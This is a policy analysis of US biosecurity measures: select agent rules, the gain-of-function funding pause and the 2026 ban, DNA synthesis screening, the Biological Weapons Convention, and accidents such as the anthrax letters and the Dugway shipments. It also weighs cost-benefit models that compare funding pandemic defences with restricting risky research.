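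Research on the unregulated control organism also became more expensive, so the rules cannot explain the whole increase in cost. If anthrax and Ebola research had become less efficient only at the same rate as the control, $1 million would have produced about 11 anthrax papers and nine Ebola papers after 2002. It actually produced three and six. The rules might account for the difference of eight anthrax papers and three Ebola papers per $1 million.

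Other changes could also explain much of that difference. Anthrax and Ebola research received a surge of money after 2001, and *K. pneumoniae* research did not. New grants take years to produce papers, and a lot of biodefense money went to product development, which may produce a vaccine but few papers. Morse notes that the study did not account for changes in the kind of research, or for the rising cost of animals and of experiments in high-containment laboratories. Anthrax was the main focus of the new spending, which could explain why the efficiency of anthrax research fell furthest. It could also be that the new rules changed less for Ebola laboratories, which already had very strict security.

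The effects on collaboration were mixed. More organisations took part in research on Ebola and anthrax after 2002, and they worked together more. American scientists published more Ebola papers with foreign colleagues, but fewer joint papers on anthrax research that did not use live, virulent bacteria. It is strange that the rules would do the most damage there, since such work depends less on the regulated material. American laboratories also dropped some foreign partners while working more closely with others.

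Some harms that scientists had predicted did not appear. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) reports that scientists did not leave the field en masse, and that no small group of institutions came to control access to it. The Army became much more collaborative. New scientists entered the field, but many soon left, a pattern that Dias and colleagues did not find in the control. Some of those who left may have been graduate students who had finished their degrees.

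Researchers' accounts suggest that the rules caused at least part of the loss. In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Lisa Hensley, a virologist at an Army laboratory, told Grant that she got clearance for the highest-containment laboratory in about a month in 1998. By 2010, a newcomer needed six to nine months to enter even the less secure training laboratory. She had also spent nine months trying to obtain a virus sample from a soldier who had died after catching the virus in Afghanistan. But the Army added its own requirements to the federal ones, and Hensley accepted the regulations as a necessary part of the work. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40 percent of select agent researchers said they had spent research money on security upgrades. Yet in a later survey, 93 percent agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

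The rules probably raised the cost of the biodefense research that the government was funding, though nobody has measured by how much. If they caused half of the unexplained loss for anthrax, they reduced output by four papers for every $1 million spent. The added cost may have been worthwhile for research on the most dangerous agents. It is harder to justify for research on the less dangerous ones, which had to meet the same security standards until the 2010 reforms.

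### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

Registration rules control who may hold a pathogen, but they don't determine which experiments the government should fund. That question became a public controversy in 2011, when two teams reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals. In 2012 the government began to require reviews of federally funded research on 15 agents if the research could have any of seven outcomes, such as making the agent more transmissible.

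On 17 October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for some gain-of-function research. The pause covered experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better able to spread through the air between mammals. Officials asked scientists who already had funding for such experiments to pause them voluntarily.

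The pause affected 21 projects. NIH later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Several of the MERS projects aimed to create animal models for testing drugs and vaccines against a virus that had no licensed treatment. The exemptions show that NIH could correct an overly broad rule, but also that it had stopped ten projects it considered worth continuing. Any benefit from the pause is impossible to measure, because no one knows whether the 11 projects that stayed on hold would have caused an accident, produced a dangerous publication or helped to prepare for a pandemic.

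### A review system with very few cases

NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when HHS introduced a new review system. Before funding an experiment likely to create a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic pathogen, an agency such as NIH had to refer it to a committee of officials from across HHS. The committee would advise on whether the likely benefits justified the risks and whether researchers could answer the same question with a safer method.

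By early 2023 this committee had reviewed only three projects. Few proposals may have met the definition, particularly if scientists had stopped suggesting such experiments. The funding agencies decided which proposals to refer, so they may also have referred too few. GAO found in January 2023 that HHS had not explained what it meant by research "reasonably anticipated" to produce an enhanced pathogen, and recommended a clearer standard.

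One disputed grant shows that a review system can miss an unexpected result if officials consider only what scientists intend to produce. NIH funded EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit organisation, to study bat coronaviruses with partners that included the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH decided that the work did not need the committee's review because these viruses had not been shown to infect people. In one experiment, mice became sicker with an altered virus than with the original, and NIH later said that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly. NIH also said that the viruses in the experiment were too distantly related to SARS-CoV-2 to have become it.

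In May 2024 the White House announced a policy that combined the separate reviews and covered more pathogens. It divided the research into two categories, with stricter review for work that might create a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. Universities had a year to prepare before the policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

### The funding ban of 2026

On 5 May 2025, the day before that deadline, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. The order directed agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The replacement came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

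In the meantime, NIH and other agencies suspended 40 projects. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute, reports that about half of these were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the others were antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen. Stopping this work seems unlikely to have reduced the risk of a pandemic.

The new policy, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bans federal funding for research that is meant to have one of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of doing so:

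- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity to it or a vaccine's protection against it
- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- making it more stable or more transmissible
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

These are essentially the seven outcomes in the 2012 policy. That policy required a review when research on any of 15 agents involved one of these outcomes. The new policy bans funding for such research on any agent if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences". If a project only has the potential for one of the seven outcomes, an independent board must review it and confirm that it falls outside the ban. The new policy also prohibits federal funding of life sciences research in "countries of concern".

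In NIH's July statement, *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit ban on research that can endanger American lives. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presents it as replacing several complex and subjective standards with one clear one. This argument has some merit. The earlier committee depended on funding agencies to refer their own projects, while the new board can audit up to a quarter of the proposals whose authors declare that the policy does not apply.

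Many scientists dispute that the standard is clear. The 虎嗅网 article reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, said the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, expected it to discourage infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology said the banned categories were broad enough to impair the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

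The policy allows the development of countermeasures, and reviewers are asked in a footnote to weigh that benefit against the possible harm. But defensive research can come close to the banned outcomes. Anyone developing an antiviral, for example, needs to know whether the virus can become resistant to it, and creating a resistant virus is one of those outcomes. Before submitting an application, a scientist has to judge whether the consequences could be serious enough to trigger the ban.

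Failing to recognise and report banned work can lead to the loss of current grants and up to five years without federal life sciences funding. For a laboratory that receives $2 million a year, a five-year exclusion would cost $10 million, so even a 1 percent chance of it has an expected cost of $100,000. That could be enough to make the laboratory choose a different project. The critics are probably right that the penalties will deter some harmless research, though it is too early to know how much.

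The policy gave agencies 90 days to establish the review board. The deadline for guidance on applying the rules fell in mid-November 2026 according to one passage (120 days) and falls in mid-January 2027 according to another (180 days). The 2025 suspensions remain in force until the guidance and the review process both exist.

The ban also covers only federally funded research. Universities that receive federal money must report any research of the banned kind that they do with other funds, but the government would need a new law to stop that research. About a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to an estimate in *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Most purely computational work is also exempt.

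### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Researchers can order custom DNA from companies. The companies can screen orders by comparing the requested sequences with known dangerous ones and checking that the customer has a legitimate use. The select agent rules cover some synthetic DNA, including complete genomes that can produce a listed virus, but they do not require companies to screen orders.

DNA synthesis companies began screening orders voluntarily in the 2000s. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, say this was partly because companies wanted to influence government rules before a crisis produced bad ones. Five firms formed an international consortium with a common protocol in 2009, and HHS published voluntary guidance in 2010. As DNA became cheaper, the salaries of the experts who examine suspicious orders took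 up a growing share of its price. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) describes the cost of screening as modest, but points out that a voluntary system gives a commercial advantage to companies that do not screen.

In 2024 the Biden administration tried to solve this problem by restricting where federally funded scientists could buy synthetic nucleic acids. From 26 April 2025 they would have to buy only from companies that screened orders, and stricter standards would follow in October 2026. Nine days after the April date, Executive Order 14292, which was meant to strengthen screening, told the White House science office to revise or replace the requirement within 90 days. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that the new version was still pending in March 2026, seven months after it was due. The order had therefore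 left the country with a weaker requirement than before, and in June Epstein and colleagues described the way forward as uncertain.

Mehta and Hopkins count 18 federal actions on screening since 2022 and three between 2006 and 2018. Most of the 18 were reports, letters and bills that did not become law, so they are better evidence of political interest than of protection. The most important current bill is the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require companies to screen orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026).

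The heads of major AI companies and some of the industry's critics signed GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*. Many DNA companies also want a legal requirement, since it would apply to their cheaper competitors. Mehta and Hopkins warn that it could benefit large firms at the expense of small ones, which find it harder to pay for compliance.

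American screening rules would also affect foreign sellers, because American customers buy 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA and a company abroad would have to screen if it wanted their business. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American rules could reduce the risk from about half of global orders. Britain has only voluntary guidance, the European Union expects to adopt a binding law in 2027, and China has no national rules, although some of its largest companies follow the consortium's protocol. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, note that many companies in poorer countries operate without any requirement to screen.

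There is little public evidence that screening has stopped any plots, so the case for it rests mainly on reasoning about where a plot would be easiest to interrupt. But screening burdens defenders much less than a funding ban does. A legitimate laboratory must identify itself and may wait longer for a delivery, but it can still do the experiment.

### The Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet program

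American funding rules and purchasing requirements cannot stop a foreign government that wants biological weapons. The main restriction on governments is the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and now has nearly 190 members. It forbids them to develop, produce or keep biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, or weapons to deliver them. It allows defensive research, so the same laboratory work can be lawful or unlawful depending on its purpose.

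The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and was one of the three governments that kept its official copies, but it secretly expanded its own biological weapons program at the same time. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. It worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and continued its smallpox work after the disease had been eradicated.

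Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons program, especially after people living near a Soviet military laboratory died of anthrax in 1979. They did not learn its true scale until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force. Ken Alibek, another senior scientist, left for the United States that year and later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The convention did not provide for inspections, so neither side had a reliable way to reassure the other.

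The Soviet case is strong evidence that an unverified ban will not stop a powerful state determined to break it. It also shows a danger in treating a ban as a substitute for defence, since the Soviet Union was developing new weapons while American work on countermeasures had slowed.

The convention may still have had some effect. It may have led other governments to decide against biological weapons, and the Soviet Union's efforts to hide its program suggest that its leaders thought exposure would be damaging. But the countries that complied may not have wanted such weapons anyway. The United States, for example, gave up its own before the treaty existed. Mehta and Hopkins note that American intelligence agencies have recently begun to state outright that some countries have active offensive programs.

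Inspections might help, but they would need to be intrusive. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq had unusually broad powers to enter sites and demand records. Even so, it took them until July 1995 to make Iraq admit that it had produced biological agents, and Iraq disclosed that it had put them into weapons only after a senior official defected the next month. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials argued that it would fail to catch cheats while exposing the secrets of biodefense laboratories and drug companies. Iraq's record gives some support to the claim that cheats would escape detection, though even a weak system would have made a program as large as Biopreparat harder to hide.

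### What the absence of large attacks can show

Supporters of restrictions emphasise that a government cannot recall a dangerous result once people around the world have read it, whereas it can restart a project it wrongly stopped, as NIH did with ten projects during the pause. Defences may also arrive too late, as the Bundibugyo vaccines did for thousands of patients in 2026. If an experiment offers little help to defenders and could start a pandemic, refusing to fund it does almost no harm and might prevent a disaster.

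Critics reply that the people who obey these rules are mostly those developing defences. The rules slow a vaccine laboratory in Maryland but have no effect on a secret weapons program, and they may move some experiments to countries with weaker oversight. The two sides disagree mainly about whether defenders need the results of the restricted experiments and whether someone else would do them anyway, and the answers vary from case to case. Few defenders need live smallpox virus, and hardly anyone could get it elsewhere, so tight control makes sense. Tuberculosis is common around the world and scientists everywhere study it, so an American funding ban would do much less to reduce the risk.

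The absence of a large biological attack in the United States since 2001, which supporters sometimes cite, is weak evidence that the restrictions work. Suppose the chance of a large attack would be 4 percent a year without restrictions and 2 percent with them. The chance of no attack in 25 years would then be 36 percent without restrictions and 60 percent with them. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that the restrictions halved the risk or did nothing should raise the probability that they work from 50 to only about 63 percent.

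Even that is generous, because it assumes the 4 percent figure is correct. If few people want to carry out such an attack, or most who try would fail, the risk was already low. In 1993, before the United States had any select agent rules, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released anthrax in Tokyo and harmed no one. The United States also had no mass-casualty biological attack in the decades before those rules. In the largest known biological attack on American soil, members of a religious commune in Oregon made 751 people ill in 1984 with salmonella, which is still not a select agent.

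If large attacks had been likely in any given year despite the restrictions, at least one would almost certainly have happened by now. But the absence of large attacks does not show that the restrictions are unnecessary, because a 2 percent annual risk would be a serious danger and would still usually produce no attack in 25 years.

Counting the people whom the rules stopped would give better evidence. The government could publish how many applicants for access to select agents fail their background checks and why, and DNA companies could report how many orders they refuse after an investigation. The new review board must publish an annual report on its recommendations. If the board also reported how many projects scientists changed or abandoned, outsiders would have their first regular measure of both what the funding rules prevent and what useful research they hold back.

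## Accidents, leaks and the risks created by defensive research

Laboratories that develop defences often hold the pathogens an attacker would want. Funding more of this research puts those pathogens in more buildings and gives more people access to them, so it could cause some of the harm governments hope to prevent. The most serious evidence of this risk is the anthrax attack that led to BioShield.

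### The source of the anthrax letters

The FBI and the Postal Inspection Service spent seven years investigating the 2001 anthrax letters. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, mailed the letters alone. Investigators traced the spores to a flask that Ivins had created and kept. They found that he had spent unusually long hours alone in the laboratory at night before both mailings, and they ruled out everyone else with access to the flask. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so no court tested the evidence.

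The Justice Department believed that Ivins wanted to save his research. By the summer of 2001, the military's anthrax vaccine was failing potency tests and supplies were running out. His institute's work on the newer rPA vaccine, the type HHS later ordered from VaxGen, was also ending. After the attacks, his program recovered. If the department is right, the prospect of losing support for a defensive program helped cause the attacks, but Ivins died before anyone could establish his motive.

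At the FBI's request, a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the laboratory evidence. Its report, *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the spores came from. The genetic results were consistent with the spores having come from Ivins's flask but did not prove it, partly because the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture. The committee also wanted a closer review of inconsistent traces of the same strain at an overseas site allegedly linked to a terrorist group. It did not assess the rest of the investigation and took no position on Ivins's guilt. The Department of Justice and the FBI replied that the genetic work had given investigators a critical lead, and stood by their conclusion.

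The charge against defensive research does not depend entirely on Ivins's guilt, because whoever sent the anthrax letters probably used bacteria descended from a research collection. The strain in the letters came from a Texas cow that died in 1981. It went to the Army institute, and laboratories around the world later received samples. Nobody has recorded another natural outbreak of the strain.

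### More laboratories and more people with access

The attacks led to a building boom in high-containment laboratories, which operate at the two strictest of four safety levels. Level 3 laboratories handle agents such as anthrax bacteria, and level 4 laboratories handle viruses such as Ebola. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) gives figures for the CDC-run part of the select agent program.

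| Registered with the CDC | 2004 | 2008 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions with level 3 laboratories | 150 | 242 | 61% |
| Level 3 laboratories | 415 | 1,362 | 228% |
| People cleared for access | 8,335 | 10,365 | 24% |
| CDC inspectors | 25 | 28 | 12% |

The laboratory count probably exaggerates the growth, because an institution could register either a single room or a whole suite as one laboratory. The number of people with clearance is a better guide to the risk of another insider attack, and it grew much more slowly. Still, each inspector had almost three times as many laboratories to cover.

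GAO surveyed 12 federal agencies and found that none of them tracked the total number of high-containment laboratories. Each agency had decided separately what to build, and nobody had worked out how many laboratories the country needed. GAO recommended that the National Security Advisor put a single body in charge of assessing that need. White House security staff disagreed, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

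GAO's follow-up, *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013), reports that there were 1,495 registered laboratories by 2010. The White House science office disputed that the expansion had increased the overall risk. GAO replied that every laboratory has some chance of an accident, so adding laboratories raises the total national risk.

The country should expect a yearly number of accidents equal to the number of laboratories multiplied by the average number of accidents at each. GAO is right unless that average falls enough to offset the growth in laboratories. After the growth between 2004 and 2008, it would have had to fall by about 70 percent to keep the total the same. New buildings may well be safer, but neither side produced data showing an improvement that large.

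The expansion has since partly reversed. The number of people with clearance under the Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC and the Department of Agriculture run, fell from about 13,000 in 2012 to 8,902 at the end of 2024, when the program had 230 registered institutions.

GAO pointed out that Ivins, if guilty, was the only rogue insider in some 60 years, among several thousand people who had the opportunity. The risk is hard to estimate from a single case. By a standard calculation, one attack in 60 years is compatible with a true average of anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 attacks per 60 years. Screening may not reduce that risk much. Ivins held the Army's certification as a reliable employee when it barred him from its high-containment laboratories in November 2007. An advisory board told the government that there was little evidence screening programs could identify dangerous insiders.

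### The CDC exposure and the Dugway shipments

On 5 June 2014 a scientist in the CDC's bioterrorism response laboratory prepared anthrax samples for a test of a faster way to identify bacteria. Staff then moved the samples to less secure laboratories without confirming that the bacteria were dead. The *CDC Report on the Potential Exposure to Anthrax* (2014), the agency's internal review, found that a harmless strain would have suited the experiment. The CDC eventually identified 62 employees as possibly at risk, including 29 who might have inhaled spores, according to CIDRAP's *CDC scales back risk group in anthrax lab breach*. None of them fell ill, and the agency concluded that exposure was "extremely unlikely", as ISHN's *CDC Director releases after-action report on recent anthrax incident* (2014) reports.

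A much longer failure was discovered in May 2015, when a private company found live anthrax spores in a shipment from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah. Dugway supplied killed spores to laboratories developing countermeasures. The U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) says that Dugway had made 86 batches since 2004 and still had 33. New tests found live spores in 17 of the 33. Over 12 years, samples from those 17 batches had gone to 194 laboratories in all 50 states and nine foreign countries. More laboratories may have received live spores, because nobody could retest the 53 batches that Dugway no longer had.

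The Army investigators described a "culture of complacency" at Dugway, where managers played down earlier mishaps and some staff manipulated the documents certifying that spores were dead. They also found a scientific problem that better discipline could not have solved. To be certain that a batch contains no live spores, a laboratory must test all of it, which leaves nothing to ship. They could not attribute the shipments to any one person or failure, and concluded that the public had not been at risk.

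Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work called the Defense Department's anthrax errors "a massive institutional failure", according to CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that some military laboratories had been inspected irregularly or not at all. By March 2018 the department had carried out 18 of the Army's 35 recommendations, but GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) found that the department had no way to measure whether the changes worked.

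Accidents are common in regulated laboratories, but they rarely hurt anyone. The Federal Select Agent Program received 215 reports of releases in 2023 and 273 in 2024. A "release" can mean that a worker was exposed or that an agent got past the first layer of containment, so in most releases the agent never leaves the building. One worker fell ill in 2023 and none did in 2024. The program has recorded no deaths among laboratory workers since it began in 2003, and no illness among the public.

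This is a good record, but it covers only select agents. Outside that program, no general federal law sets enforceable penalties for poor laboratory safety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*. The record also depends partly on luck in which pathogens escaped. Anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person, so the mistakes at the CDC and Dugway could have killed people but could not have started an epidemic. In 2004, researchers at a Beijing laboratory caught SARS, probably from virus that colleagues had failed to kill completely. The infection spread outside the laboratory, and one researcher's mother died.

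### The H5N1 transmission studies

The bird flu studies of 2011 raised the possibility of a much worse accident. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, both with NIH funding, produced versions of H5N1 that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual animal substitute for people in influenza research. H5N1 had killed about 60 percent of people with confirmed infections but did not spread easily from person to person.

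NIH leaders, including Anthony Fauci and Francis Collins, defended the work in *The Washington Post* that December. They hoped that knowing which genetic changes allowed the virus to spread would help health agencies recognise a dangerous strain early and check whether vaccines and drugs worked against it. The studies also addressed whether H5N1 could ever spread between mammals, which some virologists had doubted because it had infected people for more than a decade without doing so.

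Critics feared that the altered virus would escape or that someone would misuse the published details. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended in December 2011 that the journals leave those details out. Influenza researchers agreed to a voluntary pause, which lasted a year. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers and new information, the board supported publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to six. Part of the new information was that ferrets infected through the air with Fouchier's virus had not died. Both papers appeared in full that year.

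The results have been somewhat useful for surveillance. The CDC added the genetic changes to a list that laboratories can compare with new samples, and scientists in WHO's influenza network argued in 2014 that such findings helped them decide which strains needed candidate vaccines. However, the same change can have different effects in different strains, and Russell and colleagues (2014) called it extremely difficult to predict a virus's pandemic potential from its genes. Veterinarians discovered H5N1 in American dairy cattle in 2024 because cows were producing less milk.

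The benefit for vaccines is harder to find. The United States already had an H5N1 vaccine reserve and would have needed to update it anyway as the virus changed. The studies strengthened the case for taking H5N1 seriously, but Lipsitch and Galvani argued in 2014 that safer research could provide much of the same information. On the public evidence, the studies modestly improved surveillance and did little for vaccines. That benefit seems small compared with the risk of creating a virus that might have been able to cause a pandemic.

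### When defence looks like preparation for attack

Defensive research can also add to the danger if it leads a rival to develop weapons. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself make another feel threatened, and the other's response leaves both less safe. The problem is especially hard in biology, where lawful research and weapons work may differ only in their purpose. Scientists may study how an attack would work in order to design a vaccine, but a foreign intelligence agency sees only the research. Even a vaccine stockpile could look like protection for troops who are about to use the disease as a weapon.

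In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb and planned to reproduce a Russian anthrax strain. Officials said the work was defensive, but the United States had not declared it to the other members of the Biological Weapons Convention. In *Biodefense Crossing the Line*, Milton Leitenberg, James Leonard and Richard Spertzel later warned that some of the research planned after 2001 could also be taken for weapons development. Leonard had led the American team that negotiated the convention, and Spertzel had inspected Iraq's biological program for the UN.

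Supporters of defensive research reply that governments can solve much of this problem by being open: declaring their laboratories, publishing results and inviting foreign scientists to visit. Members of the convention have exchanged annual declarations since 1987, although many do not submit them. Ken Alibek, a Soviet scientist, had assumed that the Americans were cheating, but after touring American sites in December 1991 he concluded that the United States had no weapons program.

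Openness is less useful against a government that wants to make an accusation. In 2022 Russia claimed that American-funded public health laboratories in Ukraine were part of a weapons program, although the United States had publicly described its support for them for years. The UN Security Council rejected Russia's request for an investigation. Full disclosure could also help an attacker by revealing weaknesses in a country's defences.

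The Soviet case shows that suspicion can help a government justify a weapons program, but no country is clearly known to have started one because another country was openly making vaccines. The security dilemma is therefore a good argument against secret threat research but a weak one against defensive spending in general.

### Which defensive work adds the most danger

The danger of a defensive project depends mainly on whether it needs a live pathogen and whether that pathogen could spread between people. The ranking below, from least to most dangerous, is a rough judgement.

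| Kind of work | Main added risk | Added danger |
|---|---|---|
| Masks, protective clothing and air filters | Almost no biological risk | Negligible |
| Detectors and diagnostic tests | Test samples that contain live pathogens | Low |
| Vaccine platforms and factories that use no dangerous live pathogen | Contaminated or faulty products | Low |
| Factories that grow live pathogens | A leak into the community | Low to high, depending on the pathogen |
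| Tests of drugs and vaccines against live pathogens | Infected workers, theft or insider misuse | Moderate, higher for contagious agents |
| Research that makes a pathogen more dangerous | An epidemic, or misuse of the results | Highest |

Manufacturing is usually safe, but serious accidents have happened. In 2019, bacteria escaped from a factory in Lanzhou, China, that made animal vaccines against brucellosis, and more than 10,000 people became infected. The 1977 influenza pandemic may have been a worse accident. Its virus closely matched strains from around 1950 that had stopped circulating, so it had probably been stored in a freezer. Rozo and Gronvall (2015) considered a vaccine trial or vaccine development the most likely source. Making the inactivated vaccines that HHS now favours carries this risk, which mRNA manufacturing avoids.

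Most of BioShield's money buys finished doses, so the criticism that defensive research creates risks applies more to work at NIH and military laboratories. But BioShield's purchases may also depend on high-containment work, because Animal Rule approvals usually rely on tests with the actual pathogen or a close relative.

Enhanced pathogens are a separate class of risk because one escape could harm people around the world. Before paying for an experiment that enhances a pathogen, a funder could reasonably ask which vaccine, drug or test depends on the result.

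## Models that compare funding defences with restricting research

No experiment compares funding defences with restricting research. The United States did both after 2001, so its record doesn't show what either would have achieved alone. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) wrote that they knew of no quantitative assessment of how much American health security spending, then almost $13 billion a year, had reduced the chance of an attack or a pandemic.

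Comparing the strategies therefore requires models. Economists have estimated the value of preparing vaccines in advance, and biosafety specialists have estimated how often research might start a pandemic. The two groups rarely use the same units, but a simple equation can combine their results.

### The value of building vaccine factories early

Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) make the fullest economic case for advance investment in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*. They used a record of epidemics since 1600 to work out how much rarer large epidemics are than small ones, and the last 20 years of that record to estimate how often epidemics now occur. They put the chance of a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19 starting in any year at about 1 percent.

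They then value the harm by counting $1.3 million for each death and adding lost output and schooling. The expected loss is $712 billion a year, and deaths account for 73 percent of it.

The proposed program would spend $60 billion on vaccine factories and supplies at the start and $5 billion a year on upkeep. It would add enough capacity to make 24 billion vaccine courses a year, or three for every person in the world. It would need that much because factories would start production before trials had finished, and only 30 percent of the capacity would be making a successful vaccine at first. The world could then vaccinate 70 percent of its people within six months, about seven months sooner than if governments waited for the pandemic before building.

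Up to the end of the next major pandemic, the program would cost $35 billion more than waiting, in present value, and bring $539 billion more in benefits, for a net gain of $504 billion. Glennerster and colleagues varied their assumptions one at a time to see how much the gain depended on each.

| Assumption | Gain over waiting |
|---|---|
| Original assumptions | $504 billion |
| Pandemics are half as likely | $293 billion |
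| Vaccines avert 30 percent of the harm that other measures leave, instead of 50 percent | $288 billion |
| Discount rate of 6 percent instead of 4 percent | $328 billion |
| Discount rate of 2 percent | $1,045 billion |
| Pandemics can be much deadlier than the 1918 influenza | $1,255 billion |

Pandemics would have to be about 20 times rarer than estimated before waiting became the better choice. The gain is also large enough to justify one country acting alone, at an estimated $61 billion for the United States. Companies have much less reason to build the factories themselves, because COVID-19 vaccines sold for $6 to $40, while an earlier study valued the capacity to make one more course a year at $5,800 in early 2021.

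Glennerster and colleagues assume that drug companies will rent the spare capacity between pandemics and so cover 70 percent of its cost. That looks optimistic, given that BARDA's three manufacturing centres stood almost empty. Setting the rental income to zero in the paper's cost equation raises the program's cost from $50 billion to about $153 billion and cuts the gain to about $400 billion. The program would then break even if it delivered about a quarter of the extra benefits that Glennerster and colleagues predict, but not if its factories could not produce safe vaccine at all.

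Extra factories also help only when limited production is delaying vaccination. Glennerster and colleagues argue that limited production caused most of the two-year delay in vaccinating the world against COVID-19. In the 2026 Bundibugyo outbreak, by contrast, doses of one vaccine were available months before its efficacy trial could use them.

### The price of a vaccine that is ready for an outbreak

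*Estimating the cost of vaccine development against epidemic infectious diseases* (Gouglas et al., 2018) estimates the cost of having at least one vaccine ready for an efficacy trial against each of 11 diseases, including Lassa fever, MERS and Nipah. The estimate stops at the end of phase 2a, the early human tests of safety and immune response, because researchers can rarely measure efficacy without an outbreak.

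The study identified 224 vaccine candidates and collected 138 cost figures from developers and from CEPI. Taking one candidate from animal studies to the end of phase 2a costs $31 million to $68 million if nothing goes wrong, but most candidates fail. At the lowest success rates in the literature, 41 percent pass preclinical work, 50 percent of those pass phase 1 and 22 percent of the remainder pass phase 2, so about one in 22 passes all three stages. A funder starting from scratch would need 11 to 21 candidates, at a total cost of $319 million to $469 million, to expect one success, which is why relying on a single award to VaxGen was so risky.

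Gouglas and colleagues estimate a minimum cost of $2.8 billion to $3.7 billion for the whole list. The estimate falls to $1.6 billion if costs are low and success rates high, and rises to $6.8 billion if costs are high and success rates low. Developers that had already licensed a vaccine reported higher costs than newcomers did. If their experience also makes them more likely to succeed, choosing the cheapest developer may cost more overall.

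Even $6.8 billion is less than 1 percent of the yearly loss that Glennerster and colleagues expect from pandemics. This comparison overstates the case for the vaccines, however, because most diseases on the list have never caused a pandemic and may account for little of that loss. The $6.8 billion estimate also leaves out basic research, efficacy trials and the doses needed to run them. Uganda's fast vaccine trial in 2025 depended on having such doses ready.

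A list of diseases can also miss the next virus. Gouglas and colleagues budgeted nothing more for Ebola because two vaccine candidates had already passed phase 2. A government that had paid for their entire portfolio in 2018 would still have lacked a vaccine designed for Bundibugyo virus in 2026.

### How often research might start a pandemic

According to NSABB (2016), the government's biosecurity advisory board, NIH commissioned the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to assess gain-of-function research independently during the funding pause that began in 2014. The project's leader, Casagrande (2016), summarised the results for the board in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*. His team asked how much risk scientists add when they work with altered influenza viruses and coronaviruses instead of natural ones. They multiplied together the chance that an infection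 gets out of the laboratory, the chance that the resulting outbreak escapes local control, and the harm a pandemic would do.

Most alterations added little risk or none. The main exception was an influenza virus that spread as well as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5 percent of the people it infected, which would be more dangerous than any known natural strain. The team also considered theft and sabotage. Even one deliberate infection of the public every 50 to 200 years would pose as much risk as accidents. Casagrande concluded that security deserves as much attention as safety.

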